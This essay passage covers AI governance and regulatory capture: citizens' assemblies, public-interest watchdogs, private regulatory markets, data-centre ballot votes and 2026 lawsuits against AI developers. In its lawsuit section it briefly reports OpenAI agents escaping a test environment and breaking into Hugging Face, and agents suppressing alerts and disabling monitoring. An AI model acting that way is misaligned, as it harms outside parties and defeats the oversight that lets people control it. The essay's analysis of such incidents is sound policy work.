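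Consensus conferences give outsiders a chance to examine the assumptions behind expert advice. Whoever draws up the list of experts or writes the introduction can weaken that chance. Funding can weaken it too. The Danish government cut the funding of the Danish Board of Technology, which in 2012 became a foundation that also takes on projects for outside clients. EPTA's *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions*, published by a network of European technology assessment bodies, mentions planned rules to keep these projects independent of the clients who pay for them. But such rules can't make clients fund questions they don't want asked.

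A citizens' panel is harder for a government to ignore if the government has committed to responding. When Ireland's parliament set up a Citizens' Assembly in 2016, it required the government to respond to every recommendation. The assembly's 99 randomly selected members recommended changing the constitutional ban on abortion. A parliamentary committee took up the proposal, and in 2018 the public voted about two to one to remove the ban.

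A French climate assembly of 150 people chosen by lot considered whether to proceed with a technology. In 2020 it asked for a moratorium on 5G mobile networks until studies had assessed their effects on health and the climate. President Macron had promised to pass on the assembly's proposals "without filter". But that September he mocked calls for a pause on 5G as a wish to return to the oil lamp, and two weeks later the state began to auction the frequencies.

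The Irish and French governments both responded, but the Irish assembly's proposal went to a referendum, while the French president could refuse. A duty to respond therefore matters much more when someone other than the government can act on the proposal. A government can also protect itself from the start by choosing a subject on which it doesn't mind losing.

### Guarding the regulator

Panels and assemblies meet for a few weekends, while a regulator deals with companies every day. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite proposed a permanent watchdog, under a scheme they called tripartism. A public-interest group would get all the information the regulator has, a seat at its negotiations with companies, and the same power as the regulator to take a company to court.

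In Illinois, for instance, a civil liberties group could read the AI developers' audits, attend the attorney general's discussions with a company about a violation, and sue if the attorney general did nothing. A company that had won over the officials would still have to deal with the group. This directly addresses Wagner's problem of the regulator who hears mainly from industry, although the group would need money to hire people who understood the audits.

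A company might then try to capture the group, perhaps through donations. Ayres and Braithwaite would let groups compete for the seat, so that a group that goes easy on the industry can lose it to a rival. But somebody has to choose between the rivals. A group worried about human extinction and a trade union would ask very different questions about the same model, and a government that wanted to avoid trouble could pick whichever group would cause less.

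Better disclosure would help outsiders detect influence, even if it did nothing to balance it. For example, a rule could require officials to publish, within a week, any wording that a company suggests for a law. This would have provided some of the missing evidence about why Governor Hochul replaced the text of New York's RAISE Act. Companies could avoid the rule by making their suggestions over the phone or through a trade association, so it would have to cover conversations and intermediaries too.

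Publicly funded research and computing would address academics' dependence on companies for money and equipment. The US government began piloting a National AI Research Resource in January 2024 to give researchers access to computing power, data and models, but the pilot relied partly on contributions from companies such as Nvidia and Microsoft. Donors could influence research even without attaching conditions, because researchers hope the donations will continue. A fixed public budget would be safer, as long as people with no ties to the donors decided who got the computing time.

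The most ambitious remedy is a new government agency. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, want Congress to create one to enforce safety testing and transparency, promote competition and protect personal data. They argue that the government now improvises with laws written for other purposes. In June 2026, for example, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, then lifted the restriction within weeks, after informal negotiations. An agency would have to follow published rules and employ its own experts.

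Such an agency would also be an obvious target for capture. A broad mandate might protect it somewhat, because an agency that oversees several industries has less reason to adopt the outlook of any one of them. But the largest technology companies sell AI, cloud computing and advertising, so the agency would deal with them in most of its work. And an agency that tests models for safety might not ask whether anyone needs them.

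### Can private regulators escape capture?

Hadfield and Clark (2026) argue in *Regulatory Markets* that governments lack the technical ability to write detailed rules for AI, and that industry standards bodies lack the democratic authority to settle questions of value. They propose that governments set the outcomes they want, such as a low accident rate or no unjustified discrimination in hiring, and license private regulators to achieve them. Every company covered by the law would have to buy the services of a licensed regulator, and regulators would compete to find better and cheaper methods.

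*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary version. Developers could choose to have a government-authorized private body certify that they meet a heightened standard of care. In return, victims could not sue them when a customer misused their models. Ball thinks a single government regulator would be a poor choice for both practical reasons and reasons of "political economy", the field that includes the theory of capture.

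Under these schemes, a company that wanted to weaken the rules would no longer have a single agency to win over, and a corrupt regulator could lose its licence without bringing down the whole system. But a company that picks and pays its regulator has a new kind of power over it. Before the financial crisis of 2007–2009, banks paid rating agencies to assess their mortgage securities, and the agencies competed for the business. They gave top ratings to many securities that later failed.

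Hadfield and Clark would have the government audit the private regulators against the outcomes it has chosen, and Ball includes safeguards against a race to the bottom. The audits should work fairly well for frequent harms. If one regulator's clients approve twice as many fraudulent payments as another's, the government can notice the difference within months.

Rare disasters are much harder to audit. Suppose a government accepts a one in a thousand chance per year that any given developer causes a catastrophe, and a private regulator oversees five developers for ten years. If the developers meet the standard, the chance of no catastrophe in that time is about 95 per cent. If they are ten times more dangerous than the standard allows, it is still about 60 per cent. To tell a strict regulator from a lenient one, the government would have to examine the models and tests itself. That would take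 expertise, and the government's lack of it was one reason for using private regulators.

The schemes also depend on public officials to choose outcomes and to grant and withdraw licences, and companies can lobby these officials like any others. Clark works at Anthropic, which would presumably be among the customers. That is a reason to ask who would draft the licensing rules, though not to reject the idea. Another drawback of Ball's version is that it takes some cases away from the courts, which Beck considered essential. Victims would lose a place to present their own evidence, although they might gain from better precautions.

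The leaders of several AI companies favour something similar. Ramzanali and Lenhart report that Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, suggested a body modelled on FINRA, through which the American securities industry regulates its own brokers. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella praised the idea. Mark Zuckerberg reportedly told President Trump that even this was a mistake. Ramzanali and Lenhart argue that FINRA works only because the Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, oversees it and approves its rules. A private AI regulator would therefore also need a competent public agency above it, and the industry could capture that agency too.

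None of these schemes would address whether to build a more powerful model in the first place. A government could set an outcome that no such model be built, but it would then have little need for a market in ways to build one safely.

### Ballots and lawsuits

Some of the strongest challenges in 2026 came from outside official consultation. In November, local measures in ten American states proposed restrictions on building data centres, and all but one went against the industry, according to CNBC's count in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) reports that voters worried about electricity costs, local control and the speed of the expansion. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) also cites pollution, which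 Black environmental organizers had been fighting for years.

These votes did reopen the question of whether to proceed, at least for one kind of building in a particular place. Residents could refuse for their own reasons, whether or not an engineer would have accepted them. The effect may spread. In Texas, where Democrats won several statewide offices, the incoming governor had called for a moratorium until the legislature could pass restrictions, and the incoming senator wanted to end a tax break for data centres. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) cites an estimate that the tax break's cost is approaching $3.3 billion.

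But a town can decide only what happens on its own land, not what AI is for, and a developer it turns away may build in the next county. If poorer places find it harder to refuse the jobs and tax revenue, the data centres could end up there, much as taller chimneys in nineteenth-century Saxony moved the smoke without reducing it. Companies could also ask state legislatures to overrule local votes, as they asked Congress to overrule the states.

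California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). In July, OpenAI's agents had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public and knowingly developed advanced models without necessary safeguards, which he says makes the company a public nuisance. He wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. OpenAI replied that every major laboratory faces the same problem and that it has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports.

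The suit is mainly about how OpenAI develops its models and doesn't ask the court to decide whether anyone should develop them. But a court can compel a company to hand over documents, which few of the other arrangements can do, and it can impose a decision the company dislikes. The weak point is that the attorney general and the company could negotiate a settlement in private, and the people whom the break-in put at risk would have no part in it.

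Bonta's complaint also relies on OpenAI's own disclosures. The company reported in October that agents it used internally could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and in November that more capable models are harder to supervise. This is the kind of self-criticism Beck wanted to encourage, and companies may publish less of it if it is used as evidence against them. A law could reduce that risk by making it an offence to withhold such reports, so that candid companies would not be at a disadvantage.

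Four days before California sued, Public Citizen and other nonprofits filed a much more radical suit against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). The nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and quote the companies' leaders, who have warned that the technology could threaten humanity.

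Of all these efforts, this suit most directly raises the question of whether to proceed. But it goes before a judge, who has to decide whether the companies broke a law on business practices and can't weigh everything a society might want from AI. The nonprofits chose the question and the evidence without asking the public, and their donors could influence which cases they bring or drop. A legislature would have a better mandate to decide on a halt, but it would first have to take up the question.
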